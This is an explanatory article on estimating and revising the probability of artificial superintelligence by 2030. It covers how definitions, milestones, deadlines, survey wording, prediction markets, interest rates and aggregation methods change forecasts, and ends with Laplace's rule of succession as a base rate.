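# Estimating and revising the probability of artificial superintelligence by 2030

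## What is being estimated: the event, the deadline and the probability

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is hypothetical AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody is known to have built one, and people who follow the field disagree widely about when anyone will. *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* (CBS News, September 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, thought superintelligence could emerge within 1 to 10 years. At the other end of the range, Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, said in the same article that current systems come nowhere near humans' general capabilities.

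Much of the debate about superintelligence now focuses on the year 2030. A claim like "there is a 40% chance of superintelligence by 2030" combines an event, a deadline and a probability, and people regularly change the event or the deadline without noticing. Two forecasters can both say 40% and disagree about nearly everything else, or give different numbers while expecting the same future because one has a weaker machine in mind or a deadline twelve months later.

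### Definitions of superintelligence

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) described a machine that could far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The word "all" matters to his argument because designing machines is one of those activities, so a machine that surpassed people at all of them could design even better machines.

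*How Long Before Superintelligence?*, a paper from the late 1990s by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", from social skills and wisdom to creativity in science. The definition does not specify how it would be built. The paper makes a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the 21st century, so a 2030 deadline falls near the end of that window.

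The Future of Life Institute's newer *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition against a race to build the technology, describes it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, omits "significantly" and refers only to "most cognitive tasks". This standard is much lower, because a machine could meet it while failing at a third of all cognitive tasks.

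None of these wordings specifies how much better is "much" better. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative model of AI progress, does: the gap between an ASI and the best humans must be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. To measure a gap, the model places the machine within an imagined population of trained people, finds its percentile *p*, and converts that into *s*, the number of standard deviations above the median on a normal curve. The condition is then

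s(ASI) − s(best human) = 2 × [s(best human) − s(median)].

Since the median is zero, an ASI must be three times as far above it as the best human. For example, if the best human were one in a million, or about 4.75 standard deviations above the median, an ASI would have to be about 14.3 standard deviations above it. No real population contains such a person, so the definition relies on imagining an unlimited number of people drawn from parallel Earths. The definition works in a model, where capability is already a number, but nobody could administer it as a test.

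The definitions differ on whom the machine must outperform, as well as by how much. Good and Bostrom compare it with individuals. The petition's phrase "all humans" could mean each human separately or all of them working together. A machine could outperform every living physicist individually without outperforming the whole profession. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, told CBS News that an AI, or a cluster of AIs, smarter than all 8 billion people together "would certainly count". He was giving an example of something sufficient, and treating it as the minimum would set a far harder test than the petition does.

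His "cluster" also raises the question of what counts as one machine. Good (1962) had already noted that if several machines communicated tightly enough, whether there was one or several would be "a matter of definition". A forecaster who counts a company's whole fleet of AI agents as one system will expect superintelligence sooner than one who wants a single agent to do everything.

The event being forecast may be that a system exists or that people use it. The AI Futures Project's test concerns what an ASI could do if someone dropped it into the present day with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, so an ASI that existed only in a laboratory would pass. Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He gives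 a 25% chance that the gap is less than 3 years and a 50% chance that it is less than 10. Two forecasters who agree about the technology could therefore give dates a decade apart if one is forecasting AI in the laboratory and the other AI in the economy.

These definitions mostly exclude physical work. Good wrote of intellectual activities, the petition of cognitive tasks, and the AI Futures Project uses jobs that a person can do remotely by computer as its test for ASI. A system might therefore count as a superintelligence without being able to fit a boiler. The definition at the head of this section also covers only cognitive tasks. It compares the system with the best individual humans and is met once such a system exists.

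### The ladder of milestones

Many forecasts in the debate are about less capable AI systems that the forecasters expect on the way to ASI. Several of these milestones depend on "research taste", the AI Futures Project's term for skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them.

| Milestone | Meaning | Test in the AI Futures Project's model |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI that matches humans across most cognitive work; definitions vary | None |
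| Automated Coder (AC) | An AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | With 5% of the company's computing power, it codes as productively as the human coders would without AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI | With 1% of the computing power, it shows the research taste of a staff whose every member is as skilled as the top researcher; it must also qualify as an AC |
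| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | The same 95% of jobs, at the doubled gap described above |

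AGI is the least settled term of the five. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, compared two definitions. OpenAI's requires highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Wikipedia's requires AI that matches or surpasses humans across virtually all cognitive tasks. Only OpenAI's is limited to work with a market price, and people were already arguing over whether a model then on sale met it. Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The AI Futures Project largely abandons the term, using it only as a loose label for the full set of milestones.

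Milestones can change even within one group. In April 2025 the headline milestone in the AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* was a "superhuman coder", which had to do coding tasks at 30 times the speed of the company's best engineer. The Automated Coder that replaced it has a weaker efficiency requirement. Anyone comparing the group's 2025 forecasts with its later ones has to check which milestone each forecast uses.

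A forecast for one milestone cannot stand in for a forecast for another. Any machine that qualifies as an ASI also qualifies as a TED-AI, so for any deadline *T*

P(ASI by T) ≤ P(TED-AI by T).

The harder milestone can be no more probable by a given date than the easier one. How much less probable it is depends on how long it takes to get from one to the other, and forecasters are very unsure of that. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 30% chance that ASI would follow an Automated Coder within one year and a 60% chance that it would follow within three. Even if an Automated Coder were certain to appear on 1 January 2030, those figures would put the chance of ASI by the end of that year at 30%. The estimated wait is also sensitive to guesses about individual parameters. The AI Futures Project reports that changing one of Kokotajlo's parameters, the rate at which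 AI improves at research taste, from 3.0 to a colleague's 2.1 lengthens the wait between Automated Coder and ASI from 1 year to 1.75 years.

Forecasts of different milestones are easily confused when quoted, as the November 2026 forecasts show. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that SAR would likely arrive in 2027, and gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, covering the update, wrote of a substantial chance of "superintelligence" in 2027, and explained in the same sentence that he meant SAR or even TED-AI. A reader who remembers only the word "superintelligence" would mistake a forecast about automated research for a forecast about ASI. Mowshowitz's own estimate for SAR in 2027 was somewhat under 50%. He also warned that people use "timelines" for the time until quite different events, such as AI taking over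 AI research, or a point of no return after which human decisions stop mattering.

The condition attached to a forecast is just as easy to overlook. Lifland and colleagues assumed in their SAR forecast that companies and governments would not choose to develop AI much more slowly than they could. Someone who thinks such a slowdown is likely could accept all their reasoning and still give a lower probability that SAR arrives in 2027.

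### Credences, odds and arrival dates

The probability in such a claim is a credence, the degree to which a person believes that superintelligence will be developed by 2030. A credence of 40% is not a long-run frequency, because there is only one Earth on which to observe the outcome.

Odds express the same belief as a ratio, the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not:

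odds = p / (1 − p).

A credence of 20% is odds of 0.20/0.80 = 0.25, or 1 to 4. A credence of 50% is odds of 1, or 1 to 1. Odds are convenient for revising a belief when evidence arrives, because the calculation is then a multiplication.

A hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given period if it has not happened before, which differs from the plain probability for that period. For example, someone may give ASI only an 8% chance of arriving during 2030, partly because it may arrive earlier, but raise that to 11% on learning that it had not arrived by the end of 2029.

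A full forecast spreads probability over all possible arrival dates, including "never". The figures below are invented and belong to no forecaster.

| Arrival | Probability | Running total | Hazard (chance in the period if it has not come before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| 2028 | 12% | 18% | 13% |
| 2029 | 10% | 28% | 12% |
| 2030 | 8% | 36% | 11% |
| 2031 | 6% | 42% | 9% |
| 2032 | 5% | 47% | 9% |
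| 2033 | 4% | 51% | 8% |
| 2034–2040 | 17% | 68% | 35% |
| 2041–2060 | 14% | 82% | 44% |
| 2061–2100 | 10% | 92% | 56% |
| After 2100 or never | 8% | 100% | – |

The mode, the single most likely year, is 2028. The median, the date at which the running total of probability reaches 50%, is in 2033. Percentiles generalise the median. The 10th percentile is the date by which the forecaster sees a 10% chance of arrival, which in this table is also 2028, and the 90th is in the 2090s. The distribution has a long right tail, meaning that arrival can come only a few years before the median but many decades after it. There is no average arrival date, because 8% of the probability may not correspond to any date.

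So this invented forecaster could truthfully say "my most likely year is 2028", "I expect it around 2033" and "it probably won't happen by the end of 2030", and a newspaper could report these as three incompatible forecasts.

Many people took *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of AI development, as a prediction for its title year. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 had been their modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. Real forecasts can also have a very long tail. The AI Futures Project reported that in December 2025 Lifland's 10th percentile for an Automated Coder was mid-2027, his median mid-2032 and his 90th percentile 2085. His 90th percentile was therefore more than fifty years after his median, while his 10th was five years before it.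 These figures predate the November 2026 revision and are used here only to show the shape of the distribution.

### What "by 2030" means

"By 2030" can mean before 1 January 2030 or by 31 December 2030, and the choice matters more the sooner one expects the event.

Take an illustrative constant hazard of 15% a year, starting in December 2026. Each year that begins without superintelligence has an 85% chance of ending without it, so after *n* years the probability of arrival is

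P = 1 − (1 − 0.15)ⁿ.

Just over three years remain until 1 January 2030. If superintelligence has a 15% chance of arriving in each year that it has not yet arrived, the probability is about 39% by that date (1 − 0.85³) and about 48% by the end of 2030 (1 − 0.85⁴). Two people who agree completely about AI could therefore give estimates nine percentage points apart because they read "by 2030" differently. With a 5% chance each year, the gap would be only about four points, between 14.3% and 18.5%.

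A forecast needs a date of issue as well as a deadline, because the probability depends on how much time is left. By the same formula, if superintelligence has not arrived by December 2027, the probability that it arrives by the end of 2030 will have dropped from 48% to 39%, even if the hazard is still 15% a year.

Some forecasters avoid this ambiguity with wording such as "before 2028", which Lifland and colleagues use for TED-AI and which has only one reading. That wording still doesn't specify what has to happen before the date. A company might finish a superintelligent system in December 2030 and tell nobody until March 2031. A forecast that such a system would exist by the end of 2030 would then be correct, while a forecast that one would be publicly announced by then would be wrong. Because deadlines differ this much, the following sections list each forecast with its own deadline and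 do not convert it to a common "by 2030".

### How wording moves the answers

The clearest evidence that definitions matter comes from surveys of AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts has run since 2016. The surveys ask about the arrival of human-level performance in two ways. One question is about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), defined as AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other is about "full automation of labor", the point at which, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that some participants get the HLMI question and others the question about labor.

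In the newest edition of the survey, which AI Impacts fielded in December 2024 and published in September 2026, researchers' 50% date was 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The two events ought to come at about the same time, because an occupation is a collection of tasks, and once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see what occupation could be left over. The survey team says it is unclear why the 56-year gap is so large, though the different definitions and ways of asking may account for part of it.

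The 2023 edition, now superseded, gave 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation, a gap of 69 years. Both dates have since moved closer and the gap has narrowed. Between 2016 and 2024, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, the HLMI date moved 19 years, from 2061 to 2042. Asking about occupations instead of tasks still changes the answer by almost three times as much.

A forecast for 2030 depends more on the early part of the distribution than on the median, and the question's wording matters there too. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalyses the 2023 answers and finds that the aggregated forecast reaches a 20% chance in 2031 for HLMI, in 2051 for full automation, and in 2048 when a new analysis combines both questions. The surveyed researchers therefore gave superhuman machines roughly a one-in-five chance by about 2030 under the HLMI wording,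 twenty years earlier than under the full automation wording. The analysis also finds that the HLMI curve has been reported far more widely, so people who know these surveys only from the press have probably seen the earlier date.

The 80th percentile was 2110 for HLMI and 2843 for full automation. Computer scientists are unlikely to have a considered view about a year as remote as 2843. The older analysis fitted a smooth curve to each participant's few answers, so that date probably depends as much on the shape of the curve as on what anyone believed.

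The form of the question affects the answers. AI Impacts asks some people for the probability that a milestone will be reached by a given year (the "fixed-years framing") and others for the year in which the probability will reach a given level ("fixed-probabilities"). A person with one settled probability distribution would give matching answers to both. The AI Futures Project points to "huge framing effects" in the 2023 survey and takes them as a sign that most experts have not thought much about the matter.

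A survey's definitions can also change when later work reports its results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports the 2047 date but defines HLMI as AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The survey had asked about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Neither version is ASI as defined above. The survey's definition includes physical work and cost, which the definition of ASI leaves out, and it requires machines to outperform human workers only by a small margin, however slight.

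## What surveys, expert panels and forecasting sites say, and how to combine the answers

AI Impacts, the Forecasting Research Institute and the website Metaculus publish the collective forecasts quoted most in arguments about AI timelines. Their best-known questions are about AGI or something close to it, not ASI by 2030.

News coverage can blur the difference between forecasts of AI progress and forecasts of superintelligence. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, compared their panel's forecasts with AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence and found that the vast majority of the forecasts fell far short of the warnings. Gizmodo's headline was *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, but the panelists had forecast things like mathematical breakthroughs and the general pace of AI progress.

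### Forecasts of AGI

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results of the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues took part in. The survey's 10% dates were 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations. This 10-year gap is smaller than the 56-year gap between the newest 50% dates for tasks and occupations.

The question about tasks also includes the condition that science continues without major disruption, and the question about occupations doesn't. Someone who expected a war or a ban could therefore give an early date for tasks and a late one for occupations without contradicting themselves. The newest answers are also almost two years old, because AI Impacts took 21 months to publish them.

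The Forecasting Research Institute avoids most of that delay by surveying one panel every month. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) consists of computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. Members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in geopolitical tournaments) answer the same questions.

LEAP's eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost at most five times as much as the human labour. The institute asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that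 such a system exists. It also asked when they would agree, assuming they do. The median expert gave 80% and 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 80% and 2047.

The 2050 date applies only if the panel comes to agree that AGI exists this century. On that assumption, experts gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each by 80% gives about 20%, 40% and 60%, so the experts' overall forecast reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. This is rough, since multiplying two medians does not give the median of the products. The forecast implies a chance below 20% by 2030, but the institute did not ask for a 2030 figure.

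A footnote to the same results defines the event differently, as the first year in which a commercial system outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Such a system would be much more capable, closer to TED-AI than to most definitions of AGI. If panelists used the footnote's definition, their 2050 forecast is for a system close to superintelligence.

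LEAP also has a question about AI's impact, based on the statistician Nate Silver's scale for ranking technologies by how much they change society. The top level, 10, is for something comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave AI an 11% chance of reaching it by 2040, and superforecasters gave it 8.5%. An ASI that nobody used would not reach level 10, so these figures aren't forecasts of ASI either. Later waves have no newer date for AGI. Wave 9, covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, was about catastrophes, cybercrime and similar dangers, and wave 10 was about possible benefits.

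Forecasts for 2030 were far lower in 2022, when the institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. For four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts debated in teams. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. One question was whether Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI existed. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the median answers as 1% for superforecasters, 3% for all experts and 9% for AI specialists, only five of whom answered.

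The superforecasters' answers depended heavily on the question. They gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would say that AGI existed by 2050. In a survey just after the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined there as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. In 2022 they expected "advanced AI", which the tournament defined by a set of tests, in 2060, while the experts expected it in 2046. By 2026, by contrast, LEAP's superforecasters expected AGI slightly sooner than its experts did.

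Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, which has two main questions about when AGI will arrive. The easier milestone is "weakly general" AI, which must pass tests including holding a conversation, answering exam questions and playing a video game. The harder milestone has more difficult tests, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test and assembling a model car. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions showed August 2028 for the easier milestone and October 2032 for the harder one. According to Hadshar, the dates in October 2022 were 2028 and 2040, so the forecast for the harder milestone is now about eight years earlier, while the easier one has hardly changed.

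Metaculus has also asked how many months will separate the first AGI from the first superintelligence. Adding the median answer to the median AGI date does not give a reliable date for ASI. The median of a sum generally differs from the sum of the medians, and the gap is probably shorter if AGI comes early, because the same fast progress would shorten both the time to AGI and the gap after it.

Every forecast in this table is about AGI or a neighbouring event, and none is about ASI by 2030.

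| Source | Who answered, and when | Event | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Open | 50% by 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey | AI researchers, December 2024 | For any occupation, machines could do the work better and more cheaply | Open | 50% by 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP wave 8 | Experts, April–May 2026 | Most LEAP panelists agree that AGI exists | Before 2100 | 80%; if it happens, median 2050 |
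| Metaculus | About 1,800 users, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI passes a set of tests | Open | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | About 1,900 users, July 2026 | AI passes a harder set of tests | Open | October 2032 |
| Hadshar, Persuasion Tournament | Superforecasters and experts, October 2022 | Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 2030 | 1% and 3% |

Under these definitions, an AGI forecast is only a rough ceiling on the probability of ASI, even though the weaker machine should come first. LEAP's AGI must be on sale at a limited price, AI Impacts' machines must do physical work, and Metaculus's harder test includes building the model car. A superintelligence that existed only in a laboratory and had no robot body would meet none of these conditions.

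### LEAP's three scenarios for 2030

One LEAP question has a 2030 deadline. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) summarises scenarios with the same names, used in a separate survey. In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all five-day programming jobs, and robo-taxis can drive anywhere that people can. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, shortens years of research to months or days, and can write Pulitzer-quality books.

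In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario by 2030 and a 28% chance of the slow one. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), pointed out that the institute had instead asked what percentage of LEAP panelists, at the end of 2030, will choose each scenario as "best matching" the general level of AI progress.

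A scenario can be the best match without coming true. If AI had stopped improving in 2025, "slow" would still be the best match, because the panelists had nothing slower to choose. "Rapid" would be the best match if ASI arrived in 2029, but also after many lesser advances. ASI by 2030 is surely an extreme possibility, and one of LEAP's authors said that the institute hadn't designed the question to capture those. The same author accepted that the report should mention the "best matching" wording.

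titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, takes up a further problem, that a share of panelists is not a probability. Suppose someone thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, they expect the panel to recognise it with 90% probability, and if it doesn't, they see a 20% chance that the panel will say "rapid" anyway. The probability that the panel says "rapid" is then

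0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 36%.

LEAP actually asked what share of panelists would choose "rapid", so the best answer also depends on how errors are scored. Suppose 90% of panelists would choose "rapid" in a rapid world and 20% in any other. The expected share is again 36%, and a forecaster should give that figure if the institute penalises the square of the error, as titotal reports it does. If the penalty were simply the size of the error, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the likelier world. The same belief can therefore lead to an answer of 20%, 23% or 36%. Few people would work this out during a long survey, and one superforecaster who took part has admitted misreading the question.

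The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". It also defended the design to titotal, arguing that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario happened, so a direct question could never be scored, whereas anyone can count panelists' choices. The institute also trusts the panel's collective judgement more than any one member's. These are good reasons to include such a question, but the answers still don't show how likely the experts thought the rapid scenario was in 2025. titotal suggests also asking for the plain probability, and using questions about the panel to score the forecasters.

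The published 95% confidence interval around the 23% ran from 22.1% to 23.7%. This narrow interval accounts for sampling error but not for uncertainty about how respondents interpreted the question.

Later answers to similar questions were somewhat lower. In February 2026 LEAP's median expert gave 20% for "rapid". In the survey by Karger and colleagues, run from October 2025 to February 2026, economists averaged 14.0% and superforecasters 12.6%. A panelist who expected ASI by 2030 would presumably expect the panel to choose "rapid", and the confusion that titotal describes tends to raise low estimates. So the average expert's probability of ASI by 2030 was probably not much above 20%, and it could have been far lower.

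### Prediction markets and interest rates

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens. For ASI by 2030, the price of such a contract would be too low if read as a probability, because a buyer's money is locked up until the deadline. With four years to go and interest at 4%, a contract with a 40% chance of paying is worth only 0.40/1.04⁴, or about 34 cents. If traders expect ASI to make everyone rich or to kill everyone, they will pay even less, because an extra dollar would be of little use to them if they won it. Somebody also has to rule on whether ASI has arrived. A contract on whether a particular company announces AGI avoids that problem, but it covers a different event.

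Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish looked for investors' expectations in the much larger market for government bonds. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023; EMH stands for efficient-market hypothesis), they argue that people who expect AI to transform the world soon have less reason to save, because it could make them too rich to need their savings or kill them before they can spend them. Borrowers must then offer more to attract lenders, so real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise.

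A simple version of the standard economic model shows how large the effect could be. Let *r* be the real interest rate on a one-year loan, ρ people's impatience and *g* the growth of their consumption over the year. If an extra dollar matters half as much to someone who is twice as rich, then

1 + r = (1 + ρ) / E[1/(1 + g)],

where E stands for the average over possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. A future in which everyone dies contributes zero to it.

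In an invented example with impatience of 1% and certain growth of 2%, the one-year interest rate is about 3%. If there is a 20% chance that AI will raise that year's growth to 30%, the rate rises to 7.7%. If there is instead a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone, it rises to about 29%. The yield on a thirty-year bond would rise by less, because it averages over many years, most of them ordinary.

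Long-term real interest rates were low in early 2023, and Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from this that markets were not expecting transformative AI, safe or unsafe, within thirty years. If markets were wrong, anyone confident of short timelines could profit by borrowing or by betting on higher rates.

The argument's weak point for forecasting ASI is its assumption about growth. Karger, Halperin and colleagues asked economists about annual US growth over the five years to 2030. The median answer was 2.5% overall and 3.3% if AI progress is rapid. In the model above, that difference would raise interest rates by less than one percentage point. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that LEAP's panelists expect rapid progress to bring advanced economies to 5% growth in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance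 of at least 10%. Investors who shared these forecasts could believe that ASI was coming and still lend at ordinary rates. Low rates are therefore evidence against explosive growth or extinction in the near future, but only weak evidence against ASI.

Other objections concern the rates themselves. People who fear losing their jobs to AI may save more, which pushes rates down. Central banks, government borrowing and ageing populations also move rates, so a rise would not show that investors had changed their minds about AI. The few investors with short timelines may also be unable to move such a large market. Their bet pays off in time to be useful only if other investors come to agree with them before the technology arrives. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish expect this to happen, since rates should rise as soon as enough people are convinced.

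### Mean, median and geometric mean of odds

Suppose four people forecast the same event by the same deadline, and their invented answers are 2%, 10%, 50% and 80%. The mean is 35.5%. The median, halfway between the two middle answers, is 30%. The geometric mean of odds multiplies the odds together and takes the *n*th root, where *n* is the number of forecasters:

O = (O₁ × O₂ × … × Oₙ)^(1/n), and then p = O/(1 + O).

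The four odds are 0.0204, 0.111, 1 and 4. Their product is 0.00907, and the fourth root of that is 0.309, which corresponds to a combined probability of about 24%. The choice of method changes the answer by almost 12 percentage points.

The mean is the right choice when each forecast comes from a different theory of how AI will develop, exactly one of the theories is true, and nobody knows which. If the theories are equally likely, the probability of the event is the average of the forecasts. Averaging also keeps a set of probabilities adding up to 100%, which is useful for a forecast spread over many years. Medians don't guarantee that. In the Karger survey, the median probabilities that economists and AI experts, taken together, gave to slow, moderate and rapid progress were 30%, 50% and 10%, which add up to only 90%.

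The median suits large surveys in which some people have misread the question or typed a careless number, because it isn't affected by how extreme their answers are. In the same survey, the economists' mean for rapid progress was 14.0% and their median 10%, because a minority gave much higher figures. The case for using the median is weaker if one thinks that minority noticed something the others missed, since using it discards that information.

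An advantage of the geometric mean of odds is that, when new evidence changes every forecaster's odds by the same factor, the result is the same whether they update before or after their forecasts are combined. If a test result makes all four forecasters double their odds, the result is 38% in either order. With the mean, it is 44% if they update first and 52% if their forecasts are combined first. The drawback is that very low forecasts have a lot of influence. If the lowest of the four answers were 0.1% instead of 2%, the geometric mean of odds would fall from 24% to 13%, while the mean would barely change, at 35%. Hardly anyone can confidently tell a 2% chance of ASI from a 0.1% chance. A single forecast of zero would make the geometric mean of odds zero.

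Some forecasters then "extremize" the combined figure, which means pushing it away from 50% by raising the odds to a power greater than 1. With a power of 1.5, the 24% becomes about 15%. They do this because each person may know something the others don't. Suppose two people start at 50%, and separate pieces of evidence move each of them to 70%, or odds of 2.33. Someone with both pieces of evidence would have odds of 2.33², about 5.4, which is a probability of 84%. Any average of the two forecasts would still be 70%.

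For ASI by 2030, 50% may be the wrong point to push the combined forecast away from. If two forecasters both start at 10% (odds of 1/9) and separate evidence takes each of them to 20% (odds of 1/4), each piece of evidence has multiplied the odds by 2.25. Together they should give odds of 1/9 × 2.25² ≈ 0.56, or 36%. Squaring the odds of 20%, which assumes a starting point of 50%, gives 6%. The adjustment is justified only when the forecasters have different evidence and we know roughly where they started.

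When forecasts are given as dates, you can combine either the dates or the probabilities. Suppose three forecasters have 10th percentiles of 2028, 2035 and 2045. The median date is 2035, which suggests a combined probability of less than 10% by 2030. But if their probabilities for 2030 are 40%, 3% and 1%, the mean is almost 15%, because it reflects the first forecaster's high probability, which the median date hides.

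Karger and colleagues combined their growth forecasts in two ways, by taking the median of each percentile and by averaging whole distributions. Assuming rapid progress, the economists' median 10th and 90th percentiles for growth to 2030 were 1.2% and 5.5%. Averaging widened the range to between 1.2% and 6.4%, because it keeps the disagreement between people. The researchers prefer the medians for their main results and cite evidence that these may be more accurate. For LEAP as a whole, Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts, which medians leave out, accounted for roughly half of the total variation in forecasts. The experts' own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

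### Who answers, and what they have all read

No formula for combining forecasts can correct for the experts who did not respond. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 completed the survey, which took about eight hours. The researchers reweighted the economists' answers by experience and region to match the people they had invited, which made little difference. Those weights can't correct for an economist's interest in AI, which probably affects both the forecast and the willingness to complete the survey. In LEAP, the median economist gave rapid progress a 20% probability, twice the figure in the Karger survey. The two surveys recruited different economists and ran at slightly different times, and either could explain the gap.

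Skilled forecasters can differ even more. In October 2022, the Persuasion Tournament's superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030. Less than three months later, Hadshar notes, the forecasting group Samotsvety gave AGI by 2030 a 31% chance. Samotsvety used a different definition, and ChatGPT had come out in between, but neither seems enough to explain a thirtyfold difference. Any average of the two forecasts would depend mainly on how many people one included from each group. Past accuracy is little help in deciding how to weight superforecasters against experts, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two about equally accurate on 38 short-range questions.

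Forecasters also learn from each other. The tournament teams cited other people's opinions in arguing for both early and late dates, and some participants discussed whether Metaculus was too optimistic about AI. Averaging their forecasts with Metaculus's therefore counts part of Metaculus twice. During the debates, the spread of the superforecasters' estimates of when advanced AI would arrive shrank by 38%, while the spread among the AI specialists grew by 35%. The superforecasters may have converged because good arguments persuaded them, or because they moved towards the group.

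A standard formula shows how much this limits a large survey. If *c* is the correlation between any two forecasters' errors, then *n* forecasters are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

independent ones. With an illustrative correlation of 0.2, twenty people are worth about 4.2 independent forecasters, and the 2,778 researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey are worth 5.0. However many more researchers of the same kind AI Impacts recruited, the number could never rise above 5.

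## Starting from base rates

A base rate is how often similar events have happened. A forecaster can use one as a starting estimate before looking at current AI systems or other people's opinions of them. But nobody has ever built a superintelligence, so the forecaster has to decide which events count as similar, and the estimate depends mostly on that choice.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The simplest approach treats every year of AI research as a failed attempt to build superintelligence. Histories of the field usually begin with a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so by the end of 2026 there will have been 70 years of research without success. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating probabilities from records like this one. He illustrated it by asking how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen every day so far.

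Laplace assumed that every attempt has the same unknown chance of success, *p*, and that before the first attempt all values of *p* from 0 to 1 are equally likely. For any given *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The average over all values of *p* is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1).

In the same way, the chance of *n* + *m* failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second result by the first gives the chance that the next *m* attempts fail, given that the first *n* did. The chance of at least one success in the next *m* attempts is therefore

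P = 1 − (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

After 70 years of failure, and with four years left until the end of 2030, the probability of success by then is 1 − 71/75, or about 5%. Counting in months, with 840 failures and 48 attempts to come, also gives about 5%.

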